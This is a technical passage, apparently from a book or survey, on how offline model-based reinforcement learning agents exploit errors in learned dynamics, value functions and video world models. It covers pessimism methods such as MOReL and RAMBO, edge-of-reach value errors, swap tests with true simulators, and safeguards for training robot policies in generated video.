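*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Any unknown pair sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays for ever and receives a large negative reward at every step. In the practical version, a pair is unknown if any two of four networks disagree by more than a threshold.

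If the model's rollouts start from the right states, a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its real return by at most 2γαR/(1−γ)², where rewards lie between −R and R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 20 points, and no return can exceed 100.

Pessimism can also reduce the reward earned, because the best policy may need to enter an unknown region. This loss is at most 2R/(1−γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters such a region. With the same γ and R, the limit is 181 points if T is 10 and 1.3 points if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method using only the recordings can do much better.

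An agent that planned in the same kind of model as MOReL, but without HALT, learned well at first. On several robots, however, its real performance dropped after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. MOReL's performance rose almost steadily, and its predicted return never substantially exceeded its real return.

MOPO lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first risky step with a large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends the rollout, but with a reward of zero afterwards. An agent that expects to lose points by continuing would then gain by ending the rollout early, as in the tokamak simulator.

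### RAMBO: a model trained against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty because they consider such estimates unreliable for neural networks. They train the model to make the policy look bad while still fitting the recordings. The model minimises

λ V(π) − average log-probability of the recorded outcomes,

where V(π) is the policy's value in the model. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the model. The second term holds the model close to the facts where there are recordings. Elsewhere only the first term applies, so the model learns to predict bad outcomes there.

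In the ideal version, the policy maximises its return under the worst model that fits the recordings closely enough. With high probability, this worst-case value is no higher than the real value, and the policy is nearly as good as any policy whose behaviour the recordings cover. The practical algorithm replaces the constraint on fit with the fixed weight λ and only approximates the worst model.

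RAMBO scored an average of 69 across 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots, compared with 58 when Rigter and colleagues set λ to zero for every set. On some sets, though, λ = 0 gave the best result.

The guarantees for MOPO, MOReL and RAMBO all concern the proxy reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL assume a known reward function. "Known" here means only that the formula is available, and it may not express what the designer wants. Pessimism may discourage a reward hack that is rare in the recordings. If the recordings contain many laps of circling, the ensemble will predict circling with little uncertainty and the penalty will be small.

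### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Networks trained on the same data usually share some mistakes, which comparing their predictions cannot reveal. If a robot's hand stops at 5 centimetres and three networks predict 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1, the predictions differ by about 0.1 centimetres but are wrong by about 3. The Wall recordings with faulty stored positions caused this kind of error, which is probably why penalising disagreement did not help there.

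An ensemble can also miss an error that builds up over a rollout. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained seven networks on 100 recorded runs of HalfCheetah. Over the first ten simulated steps, the average error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14, while the networks' disagreement changed only modestly. The correlation between the two was 0.31. A rollout can drift into a posture that resembles the training data but isn't the one the robot would really be in. The networks can then agree on every further step even though the rollout as a whole is wrong.

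Larger ensembles help somewhat. Ni and colleagues' agent scored an average of 66 with 5 networks, 72 with 20 and 80 with 100 on the 12 kinds of recordings that Rigter and colleagues used. But if a recording is faulty, all the networks trained on it will learn the fault, however many there are.

### Giving the agents perfect dynamics

If pessimism only solves the problem of model errors, an agent with a perfect model should do at least as well without pessimism. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated robots. They kept the rest of the training procedure, including its short rollouts from recorded states.

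With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods are all zero and the methods become identical. The table shows results for MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, and for RAVL, Sims and colleagues' own method. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" recordings also include an expert's, and "mixed" recordings were collected throughout the partly trained policy's training.

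| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
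| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Perfect dynamics ruined MOBILE on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and on two of the three sets for Hopper. HalfCheetah was much less affected.

The swap removed both the model's errors and the penalty. But Sims and colleagues also report that the same procedure fails with a learned model and no penalty. Yu and colleagues' unpenalised agent had scored 7.6 on Walker2d medium-expert with a learned model, almost the same as the 7.7 here with perfect dynamics, though the two experiments differ in other details. The agent fails without the penalty whether or not the dynamics are right, so the penalty must be preventing something other than model exploitation.

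### Values that training never corrects

The fault comes from cutting rollouts short. In these agents, the value function Q(s, a) estimates the value of each action a in each state s. Each simulated step updates it by

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state. Training corrects the value on the left, using the value on the right.

Suppose every rollout starts at a recorded position of the boat and lasts five steps, and the mouth of a lagoon is exactly five steps from the nearest recorded position. The lagoon mouth can then appear only as the last state of a rollout. Training uses its value to update the value of the state before it, but never simulates an action from the lagoon mouth, so it never corrects the lagoon mouth's own value. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*.

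The estimated value of an edge-of-reach state can be too high or too low, but the policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it moves towards states whose values are overestimated. Updates then carry the error back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 points at the end of a five-step rollout adds about 95 points to the estimate at its start. The same network estimates all the values, so raising the earlier ones can also raise the one at the edge, and the next round of updates then starts from a larger error.

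The theory behind MOPO does not cover this failure because it assumes an agent that optimises full-length returns in the model. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MOPO's best results came from short, truncated rollouts.

Two checks support the explanation. On Walker2d medium-expert, value estimates rose above 10 billion. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value is at most 100 times the largest reward per step, so model errors could explain this only if the model predicted rewards of about 100 million. On three sets of recordings, the simulated rewards averaged between 2.4 and 4.9 per step, no higher than the true ones.

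For the other check, Sims and colleagues had the agent move around a two-dimensional toy world. The dynamics were exact, but rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began heading for places it had never tried. By the end it ignored the reward and ran towards an arbitrary point at the edge of its reach. When they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4 percent of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

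Penalties on uncertain dynamics help with this problem by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where ensemble predictions also differ. MOPO's penalty correlated only moderately (0.27 to 0.49) with a direct measure of uncertainty about values. A better model makes the penalty smaller and so removes the protection. When Sims and colleagues gradually changed the model from the learned dynamics to the true ones, MOPO's performance on Walker2d medium-expert collapsed.

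### Two ways to protect the value function

RAVL applies pessimism to values instead of dynamics. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and updates each one using the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

The networks give similar estimates for states where training corrects their errors, so taking the lowest estimate changes little there. Their estimates differ at edge-of-reach states, where the lowest is unlikely to be a large overestimate. RAVL also includes a term that keeps the networks from becoming too alike.

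With this protection, the swap measures the effect of the dynamics more directly. RAVL averages 93.8 over the nine sets with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics, so the learned models' errors lower its score by only about 2 points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of the extra term for the true dynamics.

They acknowledge that the models for these benchmarks were already accurate, and that model errors may matter more elsewhere. In tests with camera images, they kept a penalty on uncertain dynamics alongside RAVL because it improved the results. So their experiment doesn't show that model exploitation is rare, and the Doom and Wall experiments are still clear cases of it.

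Longer rollouts offer another protection, because the learned value is multiplied by γ^H after H simulated steps. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 95 percent after 5 steps and 13 percent after 200. Ni and colleagues' agent, NEUBAY, relies on this and has no uncertainty penalty. It ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds a threshold. Across 12 sets of recordings, its average score was 80 when the threshold was the highest disagreement found in the recordings, the loosest they tried. The score fell to 45 with the threshold at the 99th percentile and to 23 at the 90th. The stricter thresholds made rollouts shorter and value estimates far too high.

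A small penalty made no difference to NEUBAY's average score on these 12 sets and a large one cut it from 80 to 57, but the effect varied widely between sets. On Hopper medium, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. On four maze tasks, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43 to 5. Ni and colleagues used scores from the real environment to choose some of the settings for each set, which an engineer with only recordings could not do.

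In the slot machine example, an agent with a large enough penalty always plays the machine it has recordings of, even if the other pays out every time. NEUBAY instead lets the agent try the unknown machine briefly and then settle on the better one. Trying an unknown slot machine does little harm, but a robot that tries an unknown action beside a staircase may fall and be too damaged to try again.

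### When the dynamics really are at fault

The same swap can also reveal genuine model errors. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022) studied agents that can keep acting in the environment while they learn. *Value expansion* improves the target for the value function by simulating H steps and adding the learned value only at the end. The paper compared a learned model with the true dynamics on five simulated tasks, with H between 1 and 30.

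With the learned model, long rollouts badly hurt performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the agent failed to learn HalfCheetah at H = 30. When the true dynamics replaced the learned model, longer rollouts generally sped up learning. Nothing else changed, so the learned model caused the poor performance.

With the true dynamics, most of the improvement came by 5 or 10 steps. Extending to 20 or 30 steps added little, and at 30 steps Walker2d and HalfCheetah did slightly worse. Even a perfect model would therefore bring this method limited benefit.

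Using the true dynamics improved Hopper's performance in Palenicek and colleagues' experiment but ruined it in Sims and colleagues'. This is probably because Palenicek and colleagues' agents kept collecting real experience, so training could correct the values of states at the ends of rollouts. A diagnosis made with one training method may not hold for another, even on the same robot.

### The swap test

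An engineer who has the true simulator, or one much better than the learned model, can turn these experiments into a test:

1. Train the agent as usual. Record the return it predicts, the proxy reward it earns in the real environment and a separate measure of the intended result.
2. Replace the learned dynamics with the true simulator. Keep the reward, recordings, starting states, rollout length, discount factor and training settings the same.
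3. Keep the old penalty too, by running the original ensemble alongside the simulator and subtracting the penalty it would have given.
4. Retrain with several random seeds and record the same three measurements.
5. Repeat the training with the penalty switched off, once with the true simulator and once with the learned model.

Sims and colleagues' swap made two changes at once, which steps 3 and 5 separate. If an agent with the true dynamics succeeds with the old penalty and fails without it, the penalty was protecting the value function.

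| Result with the true dynamics | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward and intended result both rise | Learned dynamics | Collect better data, repair the model or penalise uncertainty |
| Proxy reward stays low, and values exceed what the rewards could add up to | Value function | Use several value networks or longer rollouts |
| Proxy reward is high and the intended result is poor | Reward | Rewrite the reward |

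If the proxy reward stays low but the values are plausible, the optimiser may be too weak, or the rollouts may never reach the states that matter. If the agent plans as it acts, the engineer can swap the simulator without retraining, as Hamrick and colleagues did with MuZero.

An agent can have several of these faults at once. In the boat race, the planner leaves the wall after the swap and starts circling. The proxy reward and the intended result both rise, even though the reward is still wrong. The engineer should therefore compare the intended result with what a good run would achieve, as well as with its value before the swap.

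The simulator must be able to start from the recorded states. If the recordings contain a robot's joint angles but not their speeds, the engineer has to estimate the speeds, and errors in those estimates can look like errors in the simulator's dynamics.

### Without a true simulator

The simplest check is to compare the agent's value estimates with the highest possible return. If no step can earn more than 10 points and the discount factor γ is 0.99, no state can be worth more than 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points. An estimate above this limit proves that the value function is wrong, whether or not the learned model is accurate. Staying below the limit doesn't prove that the value function is right, because an estimate of 900 can also be far too high.

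Rigter and colleagues used a similar signal, the size and stability of the value estimates, to choose among three settings for RAMBO without any real trials. The settings chosen this way averaged 65 over the 12 sets of recordings, compared with 69 for settings chosen by real scores.

The engineer can also change only the value function, for instance by using the lowest estimate from ten value networks instead of the estimate from one. If the inflated estimates disappear while the simulated rewards stay about the same, the value function caused the problem. To check the dynamics, the engineer can replay recordings that the model did not train on, as with a physics engine, though this can miss errors that only a new policy would exploit.

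An engineer can first rehearse the whole procedure in a physics engine. They record about as much data in the engine as the real robot provided, train a model on that data, and run the swap test with the engine as the true simulator. This can reveal that the rollouts are too short or the value function is unprotected before anyone risks a robot, but it can't show whether the model of the real robot is accurate.

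In the end someone has to run the policy on the real system, slowly and under supervision at first, and compare the outcome with the prediction.

### Newer safeguards

Much recent work refines the estimate of where a model can be trusted. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies, to train real robots from recordings.

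Kim and Sreenath's own safeguard compresses the last few simulated steps into a short list of numbers and measures the distance to the most similar stretches of the recordings. If the distance is too large, it discards the latest step and ends the rollout. On HalfCheetah, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the rollout error, compared with 0.31 for disagreement. Some of that correlation may arise because both distance and error grow as a rollout gets longer. With a tenth of the usual recordings, the safeguard raised the HalfCheetah score from about 67 to 88, close to the 93 achieved with all of them. The accepted rollouts averaged only four to six steps, so the value function still needs checking. Kim and Sreenath also keep the policy close to the recorded actions, which may reduce the risk from errors in the value function.

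When an agent can still explore, ensemble disagreement can be used both to filter imagined experience and to guide where to collect real experience. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for visiting states where an ensemble disagrees. During policy training, they discard a rollout if too many of its steps are unusually uncertain for their position in the rollout. In a driving simulator, their agent earned a reward of 476, compared with 375 for the DreamerV3 agent it builds on. Despite the higher reward, crashes per metre hardly changed, because the agent drove 28 percent further with a 25 percent higher crash intensity.

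*RENEW* repairs the model instead of avoiding its weak spots. It is designed for people who can recognise impossible physics even if they could not demonstrate the task:

1. Use disagreement in an ensemble to find states where the model is uncertain.
2. Simulate several possible outcomes from those states.
3. Ask a person which outcome is more realistic.
4. Train the model to give the preferred outcome a higher probability, and repeat.

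For single steps, if the model gives two outcomes probabilities p and q, training treats p/(p + q) as the chance that a person finds the first more realistic. Suppose the model gives a step through a wall a probability of 0.9 and a step that stops at the wall 0.1. The predicted chance that a person picks the step through the wall is then 90 percent. If the person picks the other step, training shifts probability towards it.

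RENEW asks people only about realism. A person who is asked which of two runs through a maze is better may choose the one that reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and that answer would reinforce the model's error.

With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correct predictions in a ten-by-ten maze from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, while asking about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2 percent. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, but random questions made it slightly worse.

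However, each comparison carries little information, so learning dynamics from scratch took about a million comparisons to match roughly a thousand recorded steps. The answers also came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people, and the environments were small. The experiments measured prediction errors, not whether an agent trained in the repaired model performed better.

RENEW also selects its questions by disagreement, so they will seldom cover an error that the whole ensemble shares. If a repair makes the ensemble more certain, any penalty based on disagreement will shrink. An engineer who combines RENEW with such a penalty should recheck the value function after each repair, because the penalty may have been the only thing limiting the effect of the value function's errors.

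## Training robot policies inside learned video models

In 2025 and 2026 several robotics groups began using video generators as simulators. The policy they train is usually a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs motor commands. Engineers first train it to imitate human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve it further but needs many more attempts, which are slow and risky on a real robot, so the researchers train the policy in generated video instead. An ensemble of these large generators would be expensive to train, and the researchers rely mainly on other safeguards.

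### How the training works

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, describe a typical version:

1. Run the starting policy on the robot and record the video and the actions, including failed attempts. Use the recordings to train a ready-made video generator to predict the next frames from recent frames and the robot's actions.
2. Give the policy a recorded image. It chooses a short *chunk* of actions, the generator produces the frames that should follow, and the policy chooses its next chunk from those frames.
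3. Have a second, smaller network judge from the generated frames whether the robot has completed the task. A success earns a reward of 1.
4. Generate a group of attempts from the same starting image and make the actions in the more successful attempts more likely.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then put the policy on the robot.

Step 4 uses an algorithm called GRPO, which gives attempt i the weight

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

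In a group of eight attempts with two successes, each success gets a weight of 1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If one success happened only in the generated video, training reinforces it as strongly as the real one.

GRPO has no learned value function, so it avoids the uncorrected values that made MOBILE fail when it had perfect dynamics. But without a value estimate for the rest of the task, an imagined attempt has to continue until the task is finished or time runs out, which gives the generator's errors longer to build up.

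### How a false success arises

A false success can start with an error of a few pixels at the moment of contact. Suppose the gripper closes just beside a carrot, and the fingers hide the gap from the camera. When the arm lifts, the generator wrongly shows the carrot rising with it. The policy receives that image as its next observation and starts carrying the carrot to the bowl. Because the generator's input now shows a held carrot, its next frames show the carrot landing in the bowl. The judge correctly detects a carrot in the bowl in the generated image, and training reinforces the missed grasp.

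Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a missed grasp like this in *GroundedDream* to explain why realistic video can be a poor simulator. The usual training objective weights every part of the image equally, so the small area where the gripper meets the object has little effect on training. More video may not fix this quickly. The paper cites a study in which a hundredfold increase in training data, up to 30,000 hours, brought limited gains in predicting how objects interact.

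The recordings are also biased, because human demonstrations mostly show successes, so a generator trained on them has few examples of failed grasps to learn from. Training also changes the policy, which then takes actions that were rare in the recordings. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

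Liu and colleagues ran several saved versions of a policy in two video models and in the physics engine that the models imitate. Both models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, so good and bad versions looked more alike than they were.

### WoVR: shorter rollouts and a retrained model

WoVR tries to limit false successes by changing the generator, the rollouts and the training schedule. The generator always receives the first frame of the attempt and the most recent ones, which keeps the background and the objects from drifting. During training, Jiang and colleagues add a little noise to the recent frames so that the generator learns to work from its own imperfect output.

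Some imagined attempts start from *key frames* instead of the beginning of the task. A key frame is a recorded moment shortly before the starting policy tends to fail, such as the approach to a grasp. The generator can then predict the decisive contact from real images, without first generating the earlier steps. MBPO's branched rollouts use the same idea. Jiang and colleagues choose one key frame per task to avoid picking one for every recording.

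The co-evolution method *PACE* also retrains the video generator after the policy changes. The generator first trains on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy, and the policy then improves inside it. The generator trains further on 1,000 recorded attempts by the improved policy before policy training resumes.

The main test used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Attempts in LIBERO's own simulator stood in for real ones, and each method could use 2,500 of them for each group of ten tasks. The starting policy had seen one demonstration per task. WMPO, an earlier method, trains a video model once and then keeps it fixed. The table gives success rates in percent:

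| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Online training, no video model | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WMPO did not raise the success rate on the long tasks, where prediction errors have the most time to accumulate, while WoVR more than doubled it. The differences were smaller when the starting policy was trained on all the demonstrations. The success rate was then 88.1 percent before reinforcement learning, 89.7 percent with online training, 92.4 percent with WMPO and 96.0 percent with WoVR.

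Online training did badly here because 2,500 attempts are too few for it. A video model fitted to the same attempts can generate as many new ones as the available compute allows. The table therefore shows that training inside the video model makes better use of scarce data, but not that it beats unlimited training in the true environment.

Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of WoVR and measured average success on the Spatial and Object tasks:

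| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one, no key frames | 79.7% |
| Full WoVR | 82.5% |

Retraining the video model on a thousand more attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while retraining it on a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7. The extra 5 points came from recording the situations that the policy now reached. But most of the total gain of 32.5 points came before any retraining, so a policy can improve a lot inside a fixed video model before the model's errors dominate.

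Before the retraining, the learning curve for imagined success could keep rising while the curve for success in LIBERO lagged behind. After the retraining, the two curves agreed more closely.

### Results on real robots

On a Franka arm, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1 to 80.0 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for WMPO. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, WoVR raised average success from 15.5 to 28.9 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for WMPO. Each average covers 90 trials. Despite the large relative improvement, the WoVR policy on the Piper arm still failed most of the time.

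Jiang and colleagues left the retraining out of these experiments to save effort. Instead, they recorded attempts by several versions of the policy, saved at different points during imitation training. The versions made different mistakes, so the generator's training data was more varied from the start. On the Franka arm, this took 120 recordings per task.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. Its generator predicts all the camera views together. It receives a drawing of where each commanded gripper position would appear in each view, which ties the actions to the image more directly than a list of numbers does.

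WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. The policy outputs target positions for the joints. Adding separate random noise to each target makes the arm jitter, and the generator predicts jittery motion badly. WoVR+ instead adds the same noise to every target in a chunk, so the whole movement shifts smoothly. On a simulated bottle task with random starting positions, 50 updates with shared noise raised the success rate from 70.7 to 91.8 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for separate noise.

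Zhou and colleagues ran a version of the swap test in the same simulator. Training in the true simulator without a limit on attempts gave 94.5 percent on the bottle task and 98.8 percent on a bell-pressing task. WoVR+ reached 91.8 and 93.8 percent, so perfect dynamics would have added at most a few points. However, both tasks are short.

Across six tasks on a real two-armed robot, WoVR+ raised the number of successes from 47 to 67 out of 120. The hardest task was packing a phone into a box, which has four stages and takes about 70 seconds. When the generator produced the whole task from the beginning, objects drifted or vanished, and it increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. When it started each stage from recorded images, its estimates followed the real results more closely.

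WoVR+ therefore trains each stage separately, with its own starting images and success judge. The finished policy packed the phone in 15 of 20 trials, up from 6 before reinforcement learning. A simplified version of WoVR's key frames gave 10 successes, and the difference between 10 and 15 could be chance.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a policy with the same short stages, but had it practise each stage only as often as full attempts would have reached it. That policy succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, mostly failing to close the lid. Short rollouts were therefore not enough by themselves, and some of WoVR+'s gain on the phone task came from more practice at the last stage rather than from better predictions.

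### Policies that improve only in the model

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) reported the clearest cases of model exploitation in this setting. They trained one video model on human demonstrations and another on *play*, in which a robot handles objects without a fixed task. They then trained policies further inside each model and tested them on a real robot. In the demonstration model, training became unstable as the policy exploited cases where the model showed failed actions succeeding, and the policy succeeded less often on the real robot.

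The play data came from a robot working alone for up to eight hours at a time. A vision-language model generated each task from a view of the table, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model controlled the robot as it attempted the task. Small changes in wording, such as "slide the carrot" instead of "put the carrot", made the robot behave differently and often fail. The recordings therefore contained many slips, collisions and missed grasps.

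When trained on six hours of data each, the two models predicted successful attempts about equally well, but the play model was better at predicting missed grasps, slides, slips and collisions. Yin and colleagues then trained a play model on 30 hours of recordings, and its predictions for 18 policies had a correlation of 0.88 with real results. Policies that started from fewer than ten demonstrations and were then improved inside this model gained up to 65 percent in real-world success on two tasks.

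Variety alone does not explain the result. The model trained on data from people controlling the robot and playing freely with the objects was the worst at predicting how policies would perform. Yin and colleagues suggest that human play was too unlike what the policies do. The robot's own play came from a policy, so its mistakes resembled those of the policies under test.

In several of their runs with the weaker models, the policy exploited the model by learning actions that scored well there but made no sense in reality, yet it often still worked on the real robot. Their explanation is that the policy had also learned something useful, and that the situations that triggered the senseless actions never occurred in reality. They also found that randomness in the generated video made policies more robust, much as domain randomisation does in a physics engine.

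Long training could make a policy worse after it had been improving. The boundary between success and failure in a video model never matches reality exactly, and a policy that keeps practising the same few high-scoring situations adapts to the mismatch. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping training early, based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to its original behaviour.

### Down-weighting suspect segments

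Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to recognise false video while the policy trains. They replay recorded actions in the generator and compare each eight-frame segment with what the camera really saw. The comparison covers the look of the objects, their depth and their motion, and also includes a score for image quality. A separate network learns to predict the resulting error score H, between 0 and 1, without seeing what really followed. Its inputs are the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the attempt. During policy training, the reward R for a segment becomes

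R̂ = (1 − αH) R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

In a small test where people had marked 18 of 50 segments as false, the network ranked a false segment as more suspicious than a sound one 94 percent of the time. Ranking by image quality alone was right 31 percent of the time, worse than guessing, so looking sharp is not a good reason to trust a rollout.

The penalty is weaker than it appears. With α = 0.3, the value that worked best on two of the three groups of LIBERO tasks, a false success with H = 0.5 still receives a reward of 0.85. If a group of eight also contains one sound success, GRPO gives the sound one a weight of 1.79 and the false one 1.44. If the false success is the only success in its group, the penalty has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The weight is 2.47 whether the reward is 1 or 0.85. The method helps most when the policy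 already produces sound successes some of the time.

The results are consistent with a modest benefit. HaWMPO's average success over the three groups was 63.7 percent, compared with 60.9 for WoVR without retraining and 48.7 before reinforcement learning. On the Goal tasks, the penalty lowered success from 64.0 to 61.6 percent, although a stronger penalty (α = 1) raised it to 66.2. On a real G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29, a difference too small to show which is better.

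*GroundedDream* corrects the video generator instead of giving its output less weight. Liu and colleagues have the generator predict several consecutive chunks of video from recorded actions, and they train a second network to distinguish these predictions from the recordings. The generator then learns to reduce the difference. The second network compares features that describe how the scene changes, so showing a carrot rise without being held counts as a larger error than getting its shade of orange slightly wrong. On four real-robot tasks, training in the corrected generator raised success by 20 percentage points, while training in the uncorrected one raised it by 8. The corrected generator stays fixed while the policy trains, and Liu and colleagues note that the policy may still move beyond the generator's training data.

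### Testing policies in large video models

Large laboratories also use video models to test policies they have already trained. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared predictions from a version of Google's Veo video generator with trials on real robots. Predicted and real success were strongly correlated when the background changed or distracting objects appeared. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, and the model's predictions distinguished less clearly between the policies. The researchers also searched the video model for unsafe behaviour and reproduced some of what they found on real robots. Such a search can reveal dangers using few resources, but it can miss any that the model fails to predict.

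*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match, a correlation of 0.983 across six policies with 90 sessions each. Its video model learned from failures as well as successes, and it received the actions each policy had taken in the real session. The policies did not react to the generated images, so errors in those images could not affect their actions.

As with a physics engine, a video model whose predictions agree with real results for existing policies may still be unsafe to train in, because a new policy may learn to exploit its errors. The correlation can also be high when the model overestimates every policy by the same amount. For example, predicted success rates of 60, 70 and 80 percent correlate perfectly with real rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent.

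### What fresh data corrects

When the improved policy misses the carrot on a real robot, the recording shows an empty gripper rising. Retraining the video model on this recording lowers the predicted success of that movement, so further training no longer rewards the policy for repeating it. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also retrains its video model on each updated policy's attempts, with emphasis on failures that nearly succeed, which a video model most easily mispredicts as successes.

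Retraining on the planner's own plans mostly failed with DINO-WM and gradient descent. It works better here, probably because GRPO finds fewer errors in the model, and those it does find are common enough for a limited number of recordings to cover. A gradient planner can adjust every number in a plan to exploit one error. GRPO only compares sampled attempts, and the policy it trains has to use the same weights for every starting scene.

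The recordings can also train the policy directly. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternated between improving a video model with real attempts and improving a VLA with attempts the video model generated. Success on a real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points. They attribute 11.6 of those points to the generated attempts, so most of the gain apparently came from real experience.

Fresh data takes time to collect. A Franka attempt in the WoVR experiments lasts up to 16 seconds, so 1,000 attempts would take up to about 4.4 hours of movement. If someone needs 30 seconds to reset the table each time, the total rises to almost 13 hours, not counting the time to retrain the generator. The robot also has to make the mistakes that training in video was meant to avoid. Deliberate failures can supply some of the data with less effort. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses failures from noisy controls,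 scripted errors and half-trained policies to keep its model from predicting success after a mistake.

Retraining the video model on new data does not correct a wrong reward. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever the carrot ends up in the bowl, and the policy has learned to drop it from a height that sometimes cracks the bowl. New recordings teach the model to predict the drop and the cracks more accurately, but the reward is still 1, so the policy keeps dropping the carrot. If the policy previously relied on false grasps, retraining may cause it to start dropping the carrot, just as repairing the boat's model led the planner to circle.

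### A routine for training in a video model

1. Before training, run the starting policy on the robot. Then run it in the video model from the same starting images and record both success rates. The gap between them is the baseline, and it may be large if the policy is weak.
2. Train for a limited number of updates, save the policy and repeat both measurements. With 20 real trials, a success rate near 50 percent is typically off by about 11 points, and with 100 trials by about 5, so a small change between two checks means little.
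3. Stop when imagined success keeps rising and real success levels off or falls. Go back to the saved policy with the best real results.
4. Replay the actions from failed real attempts in the video model. If the generated video shows a success, the generator is at fault. If it shows the failure and the judge still awards the point, the fault is in the judge, which needs checks of its own.
5. If the generator is at fault, record new attempts with the current policy and keep the failures. Retrain the generator on the old and new recordings together, and start some of the next imagined attempts just before the points where the policy failed.
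6. Throughout, record something the owner cares about that the reward leaves out, such as damaged objects or the force of the grip. If imagined and real success rise together while this measure gets worse, stop collecting data and rewrite the reward.

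## Checking the reward when it too is predicted

In WoVR, a network predicts from generated video whether the robot has succeeded, so the policy trains on predicted rewards as well as predicted images. Exact simulators seldom need to predict the reward. A chess program, for example, contains the rule for checkmate, and an Atari game computes the score. Learned simulators often have to predict it, either because nobody can write a rule that recognises success in a camera image or because, like MuZero, they learn everything from experience. The reward predictor, written R̂, makes its own errors, which a planner can exploit.

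### Rewards for impossible images

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) uses Shooter, a simple video game, to illustrate the problem. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets near the top. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and gains 20 for hitting a bullseye or 10 for hitting any other part of a target. The target then explodes, and the explosion shows how many points the hit earned.

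A learned model predicts each pixel of the next image from a seven-by-five-pixel patch around that pixel in the current image. For some pixels of a target, the bullet about to hit lies outside the patch, so the model can't take it into account and draws a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

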